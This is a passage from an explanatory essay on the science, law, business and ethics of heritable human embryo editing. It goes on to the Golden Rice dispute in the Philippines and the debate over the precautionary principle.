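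To edit an embryo, a scientist injects the editing molecules into the egg along with the sperm, or into the fertilised egg before it divides. In CRISPR-Cas9, the classic tool, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to the target site, where it cuts both strands of the DNA. The cell may repair the break by rejoining the ends and losing or gaining a few letters, which often disables the gene, or by copying a correct version from a template the scientist supplies. If this works, every cell of the child inherits the change, including the eggs or sperm. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the start-up Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Gene therapies given after birth routinely cost millions.

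The CRISPR enzyme can cut parts of the genome that resemble its target. Even when it cuts in the right place, the embryo may fail to repair the break. Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos with a mutation in EYS, a gene linked to blindness. Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that the repair failed in about half of the embryos and that some lost the entire chromosome that carries the gene.

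The third hazard is mosaicism, in which the editing tool changes some of an embryo's cells and misses others, or changes them in different ways. A biopsy can't rule this out. If a tenth of the cells carry a bad edit, a sample of five will miss them 59% of the time (0.9^5), even if the bad cells are evenly mixed. The sample also comes from the future placenta, so it may not match the fetus. Testing every cell would destroy the embryo. In 2020 a commission of American and British scientific academies found it "difficult to envision" a way round this.

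The Chinese scientist He Jiankui had already announced, in 2018, the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to enter cells. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm. None of the edits matched the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000.

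The biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha said in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* that some people now treat the girls as evidence that embryo editing is safe, because nobody has reported any problems. Three children are very little evidence, because even if editing seriously harmed one child in four, there would be a 42% chance that all three would be fine.

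### Base editing in 2026

In 2016 David Liu's group at Harvard introduced base editing, which chemically converts a single letter of DNA into another and nicks one strand instead of cutting both. Two groups published tests of base editing in human embryos in 2026, and neither aimed to produce a pregnancy.

In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Columbia edited PCSK9, which affects cholesterol, and HBG1 and HBG2, which make part of the fetal form of haemoglobin. They chose these genes because other researchers had already tested guide RNAs for them. They mapped 25 chromosome breaks to the target sites in 23 cells from embryos treated with ordinary CRISPR, but found none in 117 cells from base-edited embryos.

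None of the 19 embryos injected with RNA instructions for making the editor got past the first few divisions, while 8 of the 25 injected with the finished protein reached the later stages. Among 77 cells from 13 embryos that received the protein, the editor had changed both copies of PCSK9 in 61%, one copy in 23% and neither in 16%.

Jerabek and colleagues checked nine embryos for mosaicism and found it in seven. A day-old fertilised egg has already copied its DNA in preparation for dividing, so it contains four copies of the gene, two for each new cell. Across the 77 cells, the editor had changed about 73% of copies. If it edits each of the four copies independently at that rate, the first two cells will differ about 64% of the time. They concluded that the editor must act before the copying starts, roughly 5 to 12 hours after fertilisation.

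How often unintended edits occurred depended on the guide. With the HBG guide, the Columbia group found them at 11 of 14 suspect sites, and at the worst site the editor had altered about 37% of the DNA they sequenced there. With the PCSK9 guide, they tested well over a hundred sites and found only one that was edited in embryos, less than 1% of the time. That is encouraging for a laboratory that wants to disable a gene and can choose among several guides. A clinic correcting one family's mutation would have less choice, because the guide has to match the DNA around that mutation.

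In *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, Bower, Orsi and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at Cambridge, injected a base editor along with the sperm. The editor disabled NANOG, a gene that embryos need to form the cells of the body. Of 28 embryos, 12 (43%) began to form blastocysts, compared with about half in ordinary IVF. The intended edit appeared in 39 of 46 biopsies from those 12 embryos, but injecting the editor earlier had not made the results uniform. Both copies of the gene had changed in 17 biopsies, while the other 22 had a change in one copy or a mixture of cells. The group found no lost chromosome material and very little off-target editing, but warned that a biopsy may not reflect the whole embryo.

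Base editing therefore seems to have largely solved the problem of broken chromosomes, at least at these sites, but not mosaicism. Jeřábek and colleagues called clinical use "premature". When Nature published their study in September, Jeřábek said many safety questions still needed answers, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026).

Alexis Komor, of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that the work was a gateway to enhancement. Egli replied that the method had shown toxicity that nobody could justify without a medical need. Commercial interest already exists, though. Genomic Prediction, a company that tests IVF embryos, helped to fund the Columbia study, and three of the study's authors list the company as an affiliation.

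### Which couples need it

Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can avoid it by testing their IVF embryos and transferring a healthy one. How well this works depends on the parents' genes. A recessive disease occurs only in people with two faulty copies of a gene, so carriers, who have one, are healthy. Each parent passes on one of their two copies at random, so a child of two carriers has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both faulty copies. One faulty copy is enough to cause a dominant disease.

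| Parents | Chance that an embryo has the disease | Chance that all of five embryos do |
|---|---|---|
| Recessive: two carriers | 1 in 4 | 0.1% |
| Recessive: one carrier, one affected parent | 1 in 2 | 3% |
| Recessive: two affected parents | Certain | 100% |
| Dominant: one parent with one faulty copy | 1 in 2 | 3% |
| Dominant: both parents with one faulty copy | 3 in 4 | 24% |
| Dominant: one parent with two faulty copies | Certain | 100% |

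Screening cannot find an unaffected embryo only for couples in the two "certain" rows, and such couples are rare. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit from editing for this reason. The 2020 commission estimated that India might have up to 200 couples certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

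These numbers could grow as medicine improves. More people with serious inherited diseases now live long enough to have children, and a gene therapy that corrects a patient's blood cells leaves the mutation in their eggs or sperm. For now, though, the couples with the best medical case for embryo editing live mostly in places where few people can afford IVF.

Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with couples who have only affected embryos. If editing proved safe, she would consider extending it to people who produce few embryos, such as an older woman who might otherwise need ten rounds of IVF. Jerabek and colleagues also mention this second use, which has a much larger market, but the case for it is weaker than it looks.

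Suppose two carriers have ten fertilised eggs, of which five would normally become blastocysts. Screening would leave them with 3.75 healthy embryos on average. If a clinic edited all ten eggs and 32% developed, as in the Columbia experiment, they would have 3.2, even if every edit worked. At the Cambridge rate of 43%, they would have 4.3, before the clinic discarded any mosaics. Both rates are rough because they come from only a few dozen donated embryos or eggs. Editing would help more if each embryo had a one-in-two risk, because screening would then leave the couple with only 2.5 healthy embryos. But a one-cell embryo is too young to test safely, so the clinic would have to inject the editor into healthy embryos too, an average of three for every affected one when both parents are carriers.

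### The rider that Congress renews each year

An American company can't lawfully begin a trial of embryo editing because of a roughly 100-word rider that Congress has added to the FDA's annual funding law for about a decade. The rider is called the Aderholt Amendment, after the congressman who introduced it.

The rider forbids the FDA to spend money on receiving an application for research that creates or modifies an embryo with a heritable genetic change. It also provides that no such application may take effect, as FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* explains, so a company can't rely on the FDA's failure to object within its usual 30 days. A company therefore can't get the permission it needs to begin a trial.

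A rider expires with the spending law that contains it. The House kept the provision in its fiscal 2027 bill, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Agriculture, Rural Development, Food and Drug Administration, and Related Agencies*. The Senate received the bill on 8 June 2026, according to Daily Intake's *House Appropriations Committee Releases Report Explaining Subcommittee’s Disposition to Food Law Topics* (2026). The rider doesn't prohibit laboratory research, so Columbia's experiment was legal. A separate provision bars federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos, so scientists need private funds for it.

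Techno-libertarians have a fair complaint about the rider, because it goes well beyond prior approval. Ordinary prior approval lets a company submit evidence and argue its case, but the rider stops the FDA from reviewing that evidence, so the agency has little reason to work out what proof of safety it would want. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider has "held a line" and bought time for public debate, though he thought that debate had a long way to go. The rider also passes inside a large bill that members of Congress support for other reasons. Still, elected legislators can end the ban by leaving it out of the bill, which gives voters more control over it than they would have over a treaty. In 2019 a House subcommittee did leave it out, and the full committee put it back within weeks.

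### The companies

Bootstrap Bio, a California company, was the most open about enhancement. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that it was raising money to eliminate inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits. On its website, the company asked why only the smart should have access to "smart genes". Its co-founder Chase Denecke suggested on a podcast that the company might run gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera. It stopped operating in late 2025.

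Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, launched the Manhattan Project in New York that summer. She chose the name because she considered the mission of ending genetic disease as significant as the original project, and told NPR (2025) that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". The company, soon renamed Manhattan Genomics, stopped work at the end of the year after a dispute between its founders over a Cayman Islands entity that Tie had set up, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. The centre, which campaigns against heritable editing and is scathing about Tie, notes that she once held a Thiel Fellowship, Thiel's grant for young people who start companies instead of going to university.

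In March 2026 Tie founded Origin Genomics. At its launch, the company promised to work only in the United States, under an independent ethics committee, and to limit itself for now to research on severe inherited diseases. It also hopes to offer mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors combine the parents' DNA with healthy mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, from a donor's egg. Britain and Australia allow this, but the American rider blocks it too.

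Tie has pointed to state right-to-try laws as a way around the federal restrictions. That looks unlikely to work, because state laws don't override federal drug law. The federal Right to Try Act wouldn't help either, because it covers only treatments that have completed a phase 1 trial, and the rider prevents such trials.

Preventive has the most funding, about $30 million, from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It is a public benefit corporation, which pursues a social purpose as well as profit. Preventive says it wants to find out whether the newest editing tools can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company was considering experiments abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

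A company like Preventive could do useful work. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who studied embryo editing at Oregon Health & Science University, thinks a well-funded start-up could solve mosaicism for particular diseases in a few years, and the ban on federal funding leaves few other American sources of money. But if Preventive treated only couples with no alternative, it might have a dozen American customers a year, so investors who expect a return would have reason to want wider use.

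Patents may be a more immediate obstacle abroad than any international rule. The Broad Institute licenses base editing and prime editing, a newer method that can rewrite short stretches of DNA. It told Undark that its written licences prohibit "any use for human germline modification". Someone who believes in property and contract has little ground to object to such a condition. But the condition constrains a foreign clinic only where the institute holds patents and a court will enforce them.

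### Reproductive liberty and the case for enhancement

Parents are already free to choose a partner, use a sperm donor, or have a child they know will inherit a disease. The argument for letting them decide whether to edit an embryo is that a state needs a good reason to forbid them to prevent the disease, and disapproval of IVF or unease about "playing God" isn't one. Malcolm Collins, who supports such technologies because he wants higher birth rates, told NPR that people could say the same of "any technology of the past".

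Robert Nozick gave the libertarian version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagined a "genetic supermarket" that would meet parents' orders within certain moral limits. He thought its great virtue was that no central authority would decide what future people should be like. This partly answers the charge of eugenics, because early twentieth-century eugenicists relied on states to sterilise people by force, which the supermarket would have no power to do.

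But parents can pressure one another without any state involvement. Hurlbut expects many people would use enhancement reluctantly. He gave the example of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and is offered an edit to lighten a future child's skin. That parent might find the edit abhorrent and still feel that a responsible parent should accept it. Height raises a similar problem because part of its social advantage comes from being taller than others. If every family paid for five extra centimetres, they would all take the medical risk and none would gain that advantage.

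Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, argued for enhancement at a conference in Berkeley in June 2025. His slide said "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement", and he told the audience that most people there wanted a smarter baby. He saw no real benefit in editing to cure disease, because so few couples need it. He is right that few do, and he is more candid than companies that talk only about devastating illness.

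But his plan has little scientific support. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly, and scientists often don't know which variant in a region of DNA is responsible. Suppose each edit added a tenth of an IQ point. Ten points would take 100 edits. If each edit had a 99% chance of working as intended, all 100 would work only 37% of the time. When the Columbia group edited one gene with a good guide RNA, it changed both copies in 61% of cells.

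Heart disease is a more realistic target, and it shows how hard it is to separate prevention from enhancement. People born with a disabled copy of the PCSK9 gene have lower cholesterol and fewer heart attacks. Disabling a copy in an embryo would reduce the risk for a child who had no genetic disease. The edit would also compete with cholesterol-lowering drugs, which adults can stop taking.

Some advocates support enhancement for a reason unrelated to libertarianism. The conference took place at Lighthaven, a base for the rationalist community, many of whose members worry about the risks of AI. Its organiser, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of the Berkeley Genomics Project, told Undark that AI was "pretty likely to completely destroy the world" and that a more intelligent generation might have a better chance of preventing this. A child conceived in 2030 would be 25 in 2055, so the plan helps only if dangerous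 AI is decades away or governments hold it back until then. Benson-Tilsen wants enhancement to advance because he fears AI, whereas Andreessen wants both technologies to advance as fast as possible.

Supporters also appeal to public opinion. Armstrong and Berry both cited surveys by the Pew Research Center, including one in which majorities in 20 countries approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. In the same survey, majorities in 16 of those countries called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. These answers conflict, because nobody can develop the treatment without the research. Neither reliably shows what voters would accept.

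### Can anyone consent for a future child?

Flanigan's case for a right to take unapproved drugs rests on patients' authority over their own bodies, so it doesn't cover embryo editing. Libertarians can reply that no child consents to its genes. Conception combines genes at random, and parents influence the result through their choice of partner and the age at which they conceive. If the absence of consent ruled out editing, it would also rule out having children. After birth, parents consent to treatment on a child's behalf, as KJ Muldoon's parents did when he received a gene-editing therapy that nobody had tried before.

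This reply defeats the claim that editing is always wrong because the child can't consent. But it doesn't give parents the same freedom over a child that adults have over themselves, because parents' authority depends on the child's interests. American research rules normally let parents enrol a child in a trial with substantial risks only if the child stands to benefit. By that standard, a reasonably safe edit that prevented Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills in early childhood, would be acceptable, but an edit for extra height would not be worth the present risks.

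What would have happened without the edit also matters. Screening chooses between embryos that would become different people. A child born after screening can't complain that her parents should have picked another embryo, because then she wouldn't exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Editing changes an embryo that might have become a healthy child anyway, so someone harmed by an editing error may have a real grievance. This concern applies to enhancement and to clinics that would edit healthy embryos along with affected ones, but much less to the child of two affected parents, who would otherwise have been born with the disease or not conceived.

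Jürgen Habermas raised a different objection in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003). He worried that people whose parents had selected their traits might not feel that their lives were their own. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, where he thought it fair to presume that the child would agree. Defenders of enhancement point out that parents already shape children with piano lessons and religious schools, though a child can give up piano lessons but not edited genes.

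Saha told Scientific American that "the real safety" involves the child's birth and long-term follow-up. That follow-up also raises a practical problem, because it would depend on people who never agreed to take part. Unlike an adult volunteer, who can leave a trial and stop treatment, an edited child can't undo the edit, and may refuse to be studied after growing up.

### The call for a ten-year moratorium

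In 2025 three organisations of cell and gene therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year worldwide ban on heritable editing. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, they cited safety, a lack of medical need, and social and ethical risks. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* repeated the call on much the same grounds.

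Companies that sell treatments for people who already have genetic diseases have reason to fear that a scandal over damaged babies would frighten the public away from all gene therapy. Techno-libertarians might suspect these companies of trying to block a competitor, but that is a weaker motive, since a dozen births a year would hardly hurt their sales.

The argument from medical need is strong, and the usual calculation of the harm from delay supports it. If fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit, a ten-year delay would affect fewer than 120. The couples could still adopt or use a donor's eggs or sperm, which would mean giving up a genetic tie but wouldn't cause a death. Delay would matter more in India and sub-Saharan Africa, if couples there could get the treatment.

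Estimates of the time needed to make embryo editing safe vary widely. The three organisations wrote that understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade". Amato said in June 2025 that clinical use was three to five years away. Berry told his audience that with enough money they could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The 2026 experiments make Berry's schedule look reckless, but they don't show which of the other two estimates is more realistic. Hank Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, said in NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025) that when Silicon Valley breaks things in reproduction, "the things you are breaking are babies." Thierer's argument that people learn by trying things is weakest here, and he himself made an exception for genetic experimentation.

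Some of the social warnings go too far. The three organisations suggested that enhancing a privileged few could create a new branch of human evolution, but that would happen only if edited and unedited people stopped having children together for a very long time. A harmful edit also need not spread through the population, because a person with one bad copy could use ordinary embryo screening to avoid passing it on, although the first edited child would still have suffered the harm.

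Smith and Hunt also want the moratorium to last until society reaches a consensus on heritable editing. That might never happen, since countries have argued about abortion for generations without agreeing. A ban with a fixed date and a list of the evidence needed to lift it would give companies something to work towards and be easier to defend against the charge that precaution has no end.

Whenever clinical use begins, proof of safety will come slowly. To be 95% confident that editing seriously harms fewer than one child in 100, doctors would need about 300 births in a row without serious harm. At a dozen births a year, that would take 25 years. A company could reach that number faster by editing embryos for couples who could have used screening, but this would expose their children to an avoidable risk.

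## Golden Rice and the precautionary principle

Parents who edit an embryo know which child will bear the risk, but a farmer who plants a genetically modified crop may affect people nobody could identify in advance, because pollen drifts into other fields and traders mix grain from many farms. Golden Rice is the most disputed example. Scientists engineered it to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Critics of the precautionary principle often cite the rice as proof that caution causes deaths.

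### The weak form and the strong form

Governments agreed the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific doubt as an excuse to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This requires very little, since a government could study a possible danger, decide that every remedy cost too much, do nothing and still comply. The principle rules out only one excuse for inaction, and it doesn't assign the burden of proof.

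The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a meeting of academics and environmental campaigners at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, in January 1998. Their statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. Precautionary measures "should be taken" whatever they cost, and the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof." The statement also calls for an open, democratic process that considers all the alternatives, including doing nothing, but its critics tend to leave this out.

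The Wingspread Statement has no legal force, but some countries have written a similar principle into law. Under the Philippines' rules for environmental cases, judges must give the right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt. According to the official notes on those rules, the burden of proof shifts to whoever wants to change the status quo.

### How a country can refuse a modified crop

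Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in 2000, and it took effect in 2003. It applies precaution to trade in "living modified organisms", which are living things with new combinations of genes made by modern biotechnology. The term covers grain that can sprout but not flour.

Before the first shipment of modified seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country and supply a risk assessment. The importer then has 270 days to decide. Missing that deadline does not count as consent, whereas a drug trial may go ahead if the FDA does not respond. Under Article 10(6), the precautionary provision, the importer may refuse or restrict the organism even without enough scientific information to know how much harm it might do. Article 11(8) gives countries the same power over grain for food, animal feed or processing. An exporter with new evidence can ask for a review.

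The protocol therefore lets each country refuse imports of modified crops without requiring any country to do so. More than 170 countries have joined, and they have reached very different decisions. Several of the biggest exporters of modified crops, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, have not joined. They can challenge a refusal under trade law, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the European Union had unduly delayed approvals. The panel declined to consider the protocol because the United States had never joined it. The techno-libertarian fear of a single bad rule that nobody can escape doesn't fit this treaty very well. The protocol has had more influence through national laws that copied its language and applied it to crops grown at home, as the Philippines did by executive order in 2006.

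### From a greenhouse to the Philippine courts

Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg announced Golden Rice in 2000. According to The American Spectator, its funders included the Rockefeller Foundation and the European Commission's agricultural research programme. Rice leaves already make beta-carotene but the grain doesn't, so Potrykus and Beyer added a daffodil gene and a bacterial gene to restart production in the grain. The first plants made at most 1.6 micrograms per gram of grain. In 2005 scientists at the seed company Syngenta replaced the daffodil gene with one from maize and reached 37 micrograms. Syngenta let public institutes use the technology free of charge, and farmers who earned less than $10,000 a year from it would pay no royalties.

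Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute and the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) then crossed the trait into varieties that Asian farmers grow. In 2013 protesters tore up one of their trial plots. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States cleared the rice as safe to eat in 2018, according to PhilRice, and Philippine regulators did so in December 2019. The American regulator said the rice contained too little beta-carotene to justify a nutritional claim on a label. That matters less in a country where children eat rice at every meal, and the rice's developers expected it to supply 30% to 50% of a young child's average requirement for vitamin A. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial planting.

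In October 2022, Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and other opponents of Golden Rice asked the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy for environmental damage that threatens people in two or more cities or provinces. They also challenged Bt eggplant, which carries a bacterial gene that kills a common pest. The Supreme Court sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence. On 17 April 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit for Golden Rice and ordered work under both crops' permits to stop until the government submitted proof of safety and legal compliance (Ong, 2024). Greenpeace (2024) called the decision a "monumental win" for Filipino farmers.

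The judges gave three reasons, which varied widely in quality. The strongest was the lack of monitoring. The rules required government agencies to monitor the effects of crops after approval, but witnesses admitted that nobody was tracking the people who ate them. One judge asked whether the system was to wait for a consumer "to raise his hand" and report feeling ill. Libertarians who prefer to deal with harms after they occur should find the witnesses' answer as unsatisfactory as the court did, because harms have to be detected before anyone can deal with them.

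Another reason was procedural. The local committee that endorsed the Golden Rice field trial was supposed to include an elected official. One member was a village councillor at the time, but she had signed as president of a federation of rural clubs, and the court refused to count her. It held that this invalidated the trial permit and the planting permit that depended on it. This is harsh, though the requirement was meant to give the committee a member who answered to the people living near the trial.

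The court's handling of the science was the weakest part of its ruling. Ong described precaution as a last resort for cases that combine uncertainty, possible irreversible harm and possible serious harm, and then found all three. She accepted that "comprehensive literature" showed modified foods to be safe, but weighed the petitioners' studies and anecdotes against it. In one anecdote, a doctor had noticed more skin disease near fields of modified corn, a different crop, but acknowledged not having done a complete study. The judges treated disagreement between the two sides' experts as evidence of uncertainty. By that standard, the safety of almost any product is uncertain, because an opponent can nearly always find an expert to disagree.

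The April order also froze every new application to test, grow or import any modified organism until the agencies had improved their monitoring. That would have stopped the experiments that could settle the doubts. When the Supreme Court dismissed an earlier case about Bt eggplant in 2016, it warned that a ruling could "arrest the results of further research". The Court of Appeals dropped the wider freeze in August 2024 for a different reason. Inquirer reported that the judges feared violating the right to due process. They kept the orders against the two crops.

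PhilRice appealed. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, the ban remained in effect, and government projects to support the two crops had stopped. Meanwhile, Filipino farmers were growing modified corn on 741,000 hectares. In April 2026, regulators approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reported that MASIPAG wanted planting of this rice suspended too, and argued that seeds can't fix the poverty and low wages that cause malnutrition.

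Biotechnology companies have since made their case to judges. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a seminar and seed plant visit for members of the judiciary, which ISAAA, a group that promotes modified crops, held with an industry association that autumn. In September 2025, while the Golden Rice appeal was pending, ISAAA had organised a workshop with the seed company Bayer, where participants called for a "calibrated" use of precaution. Judges need to understand the science, but techno-libertarians who complain about regulatory capture should be uneasy when an industry teaches the judges who decide its cases.

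Courts elsewhere have drawn opposite conclusions from the same principle. In *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts*, an openly pro-biotechnology review of seven jurisdictions, Kershen (2025) reports that a Kenyan judge dismissed a challenge to modified maize in 2023 because the country's biosafety agencies were competent and "we need to trust the institutions". A year later, South Africa's highest court for such appeals cancelled a permit for drought-tolerant maize after finding that officials had failed to apply precaution as they should have. In 2018 the European Union's top court put gene-edited plants under the strict rules for modified organisms but left plants mutated with radiation or chemicals exempt because those methods were old. The European ruling is hard to defend as risk management, since radiation causes mutations at random places in the genome, while gene editing targets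 a chosen place.

### The life-years lost in India

In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade because it had not introduced the rice. This is the most cited estimate of the harm from the delay. It would equal roughly 23,000 deaths if everyone who died were a small child with 60 years left to live.

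They inferred the government's perceived costs from the delay in approval. Approval is hard to reverse and new information may arrive, so a sensible government waits until the benefits exceed the costs by a comfortable margin. For India to have waited, they found, its government must have perceived costs of at least $199 million a year, which they took as a measure of the opposition's power. Their figures for the benefits came from earlier work by Alexander Stein and colleagues, who had estimated that the rice could remove 9% to 59% of India's burden of vitamin A deficiency, depending on how many people ate it and how much beta-carotene they absorbed.

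The calculation also assumes that farmers could have had Golden Rice from the early 2000s. Glenn Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, who studies rice farming, dispute this in *Disembedding Grain*, an article on Philippine rice first published in 2016. They found little evidence that activists had delayed the crop. The plants had yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew, and breeders had not solved the problem. Stone also pointed out that the Philippines had reduced childhood vitamin A deficiency by other means, from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008.

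Later evidence supports them on India in particular. Breeders there crossed the trait into Swarna, a popular variety, and got stunted, pale plants. In 2017 they traced the fault to the new DNA, which had landed in the middle of a gene that helps control growth. The Philippine breeders had used the same version, GR2R, before switching to GR2E, the version that regulators approved. In court a witness for the petitioners blamed Golden Rice for a one-third loss of yield, and the developers replied that this result concerned GR2R.

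Regulation still deserves some of the blame, because it made breeding mistakes harder to correct. Each insertion of new DNA needs its own safety file, so developers had to choose one version early, with few chances to test it outdoors. A conventional breeder would have planted many versions and thrown out the failures. Potrykus blamed regulation for most of the delay. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of regulation from those of breeding mistakes, and the 1.4 million figure is best read as the loss if regulation and opposition explained the whole delay.

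The period since April 2024 is easier to judge because a finished variety existed and a court order kept it off farms. AgWeb's *Golden Rice is a Golden Opportunity Worth Fighting For* called the ruling "the equivalent of a death sentence for thousands of kids." That overstates the harm in the Philippines, where vitamin A capsules and fortified foods already reach many children. They miss some children, though, and more of those children would probably have been better off with the rice than without it.

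### Sunstein's objection and More's alternative

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle is incoherent because nearly every choice, including inaction, carries some risk to health or the environment. If any unproven threat is enough to rule out a choice, the principle forbids approving the crop, refusing it, and any compromise between the two.

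The eggplant case illustrates his point. A witness told the Philippine court that growers of ordinary eggplant in Bangladesh had sprayed insecticide hundreds of times, while growers of the modified kind had sprayed it twice. A ban on the modified eggplant protects people from any harm the bacterial gene might cause but leaves them exposed to the insecticide. A judge who required proof of safety from the makers of both the modified eggplant and the insecticide could approve neither.

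Sunstein thought people find the principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. They fear losses more than they value missed gains, remember vivid dangers, and tend to assume that nature is benign. Defenders reply that the principle governs new activities, not existing hardships. That reading gives a definite answer, but it requires regulators to treat a child who goes blind from vitamin A deficiency as less of their concern than a child harmed by a product they permitted. Sunstein's objection does not refute the Rio version. He also supported precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments consider the losses the precaution itself might cause.

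Max More, a philosopher who helped found transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, wanted to replace the precautionary principle. His "proactionary principle" of 2004 starts from the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Under it, decision-makers should rely on science over popular fears, treat natural and technological risks alike, and count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy. They should then choose measures that are proportionate to the likely harm and have "a high expectation value", meaning a good average outcome when each possibility is weighted by its probability.

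More's rule works well for Golden Rice. The likely benefit is large, the plausible harms are small, and the harm from delay should count, as it does for medicines. The rule also doesn't treat everything new as good, since a sufficiently dangerous invention would fail the test. Its weakness is that it relies on averages.

### Why averages mislead when a loss is final

The best defence of strong precaution is *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, and four colleagues. It accepts that precaution is foolish for ordinary risks and reserves it for "ruin", meaning harm that spreads everywhere and allows no recovery.

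A gamble with a 99% chance of gaining 10% and a 1% chance of losing everything returns 8.9% on average (0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089). Someone who follows More's advice will therefore take it, then take it again with the winnings added to the stake.

| Rounds played | Chance of still having any money | Average fortune, starting from $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | $1.09 |
| 10 | 90% | $2.35 |
| 100 | 37% | about $5,000 |
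| 200 | 13% | about $25 million |

The average rises while the typical player goes broke, because a few very lucky players hold all the money. If a hundred people each play once, the average is a good guide, since about 99 of them win and could compensate the loser. If one person plays a hundred times, there are no winners to compensate him when he goes broke. Humanity is in the same position when a gamble could ruin the whole planet, because it has only one.

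This argument is sound, but it proves less than Taleb and colleagues want. Ruin does not become certain if the risk falls quickly enough from one round to the next. If the first release of a technology carried a 1% risk and each later one half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving all of them would be about 98%. The size of the risk also matters. A thousand crops that each carried a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin would together carry a risk of about one in a million, and refusing them all might bring a greater danger of famine. The argument applies only once someone has described how the ruin could come about.

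Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops in this category. They argue that genes spread, that engineers make bigger genetic changes at once than farmers who select seed over generations, and that a few varieties can cover much of the world, so a hidden flaw would cause harm everywhere at once.

Modified crops do sometimes spread unintentionally. In 2006 an unapproved modified rice turned up in American exports, and Bayer eventually paid $750 million to settle with farmers. ABC News' *Malaysian farmers, environmental groups call for rejection of GMO rice trial* (2026) reports that 61 organisations opposed even a trial inside an insect-proof net house, partly because Malaysian law gives farmers too little compensation for contamination. The risk of uncompensated contamination is a good reason for a liability law but a poor reason to block the trial, since the regulator acknowledged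 that toxicity data were missing and getting them requires more testing.

Golden Rice seems unlikely to cause ruin by spreading. Rice mostly pollinates itself, and a witness against Golden Rice said its pollen travels up to 110 metres. Another witness told the court that contamination "goes exponentially", but a gene normally multiplies like that only if it helps the plant survive or reproduce, and there is no known reason why beta-carotene in the grain would. Farmers have grown genetically modified crops since 1996 and now plant more than 200 million hectares a year. Resistant weeds and insects have cost them money but have not come close to causing ruin. A slow or rare harm could have escaped notice, particularly where nobody monitors the people who eat the crops.

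The argument that planting one variety everywhere is dangerous is more convincing, but it also applies to conventional breeding. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop because most of the country's conventionally bred hybrids shared the same weakness. Golden Rice adds little to that danger because breeders cross it into local varieties.

### Gene drives

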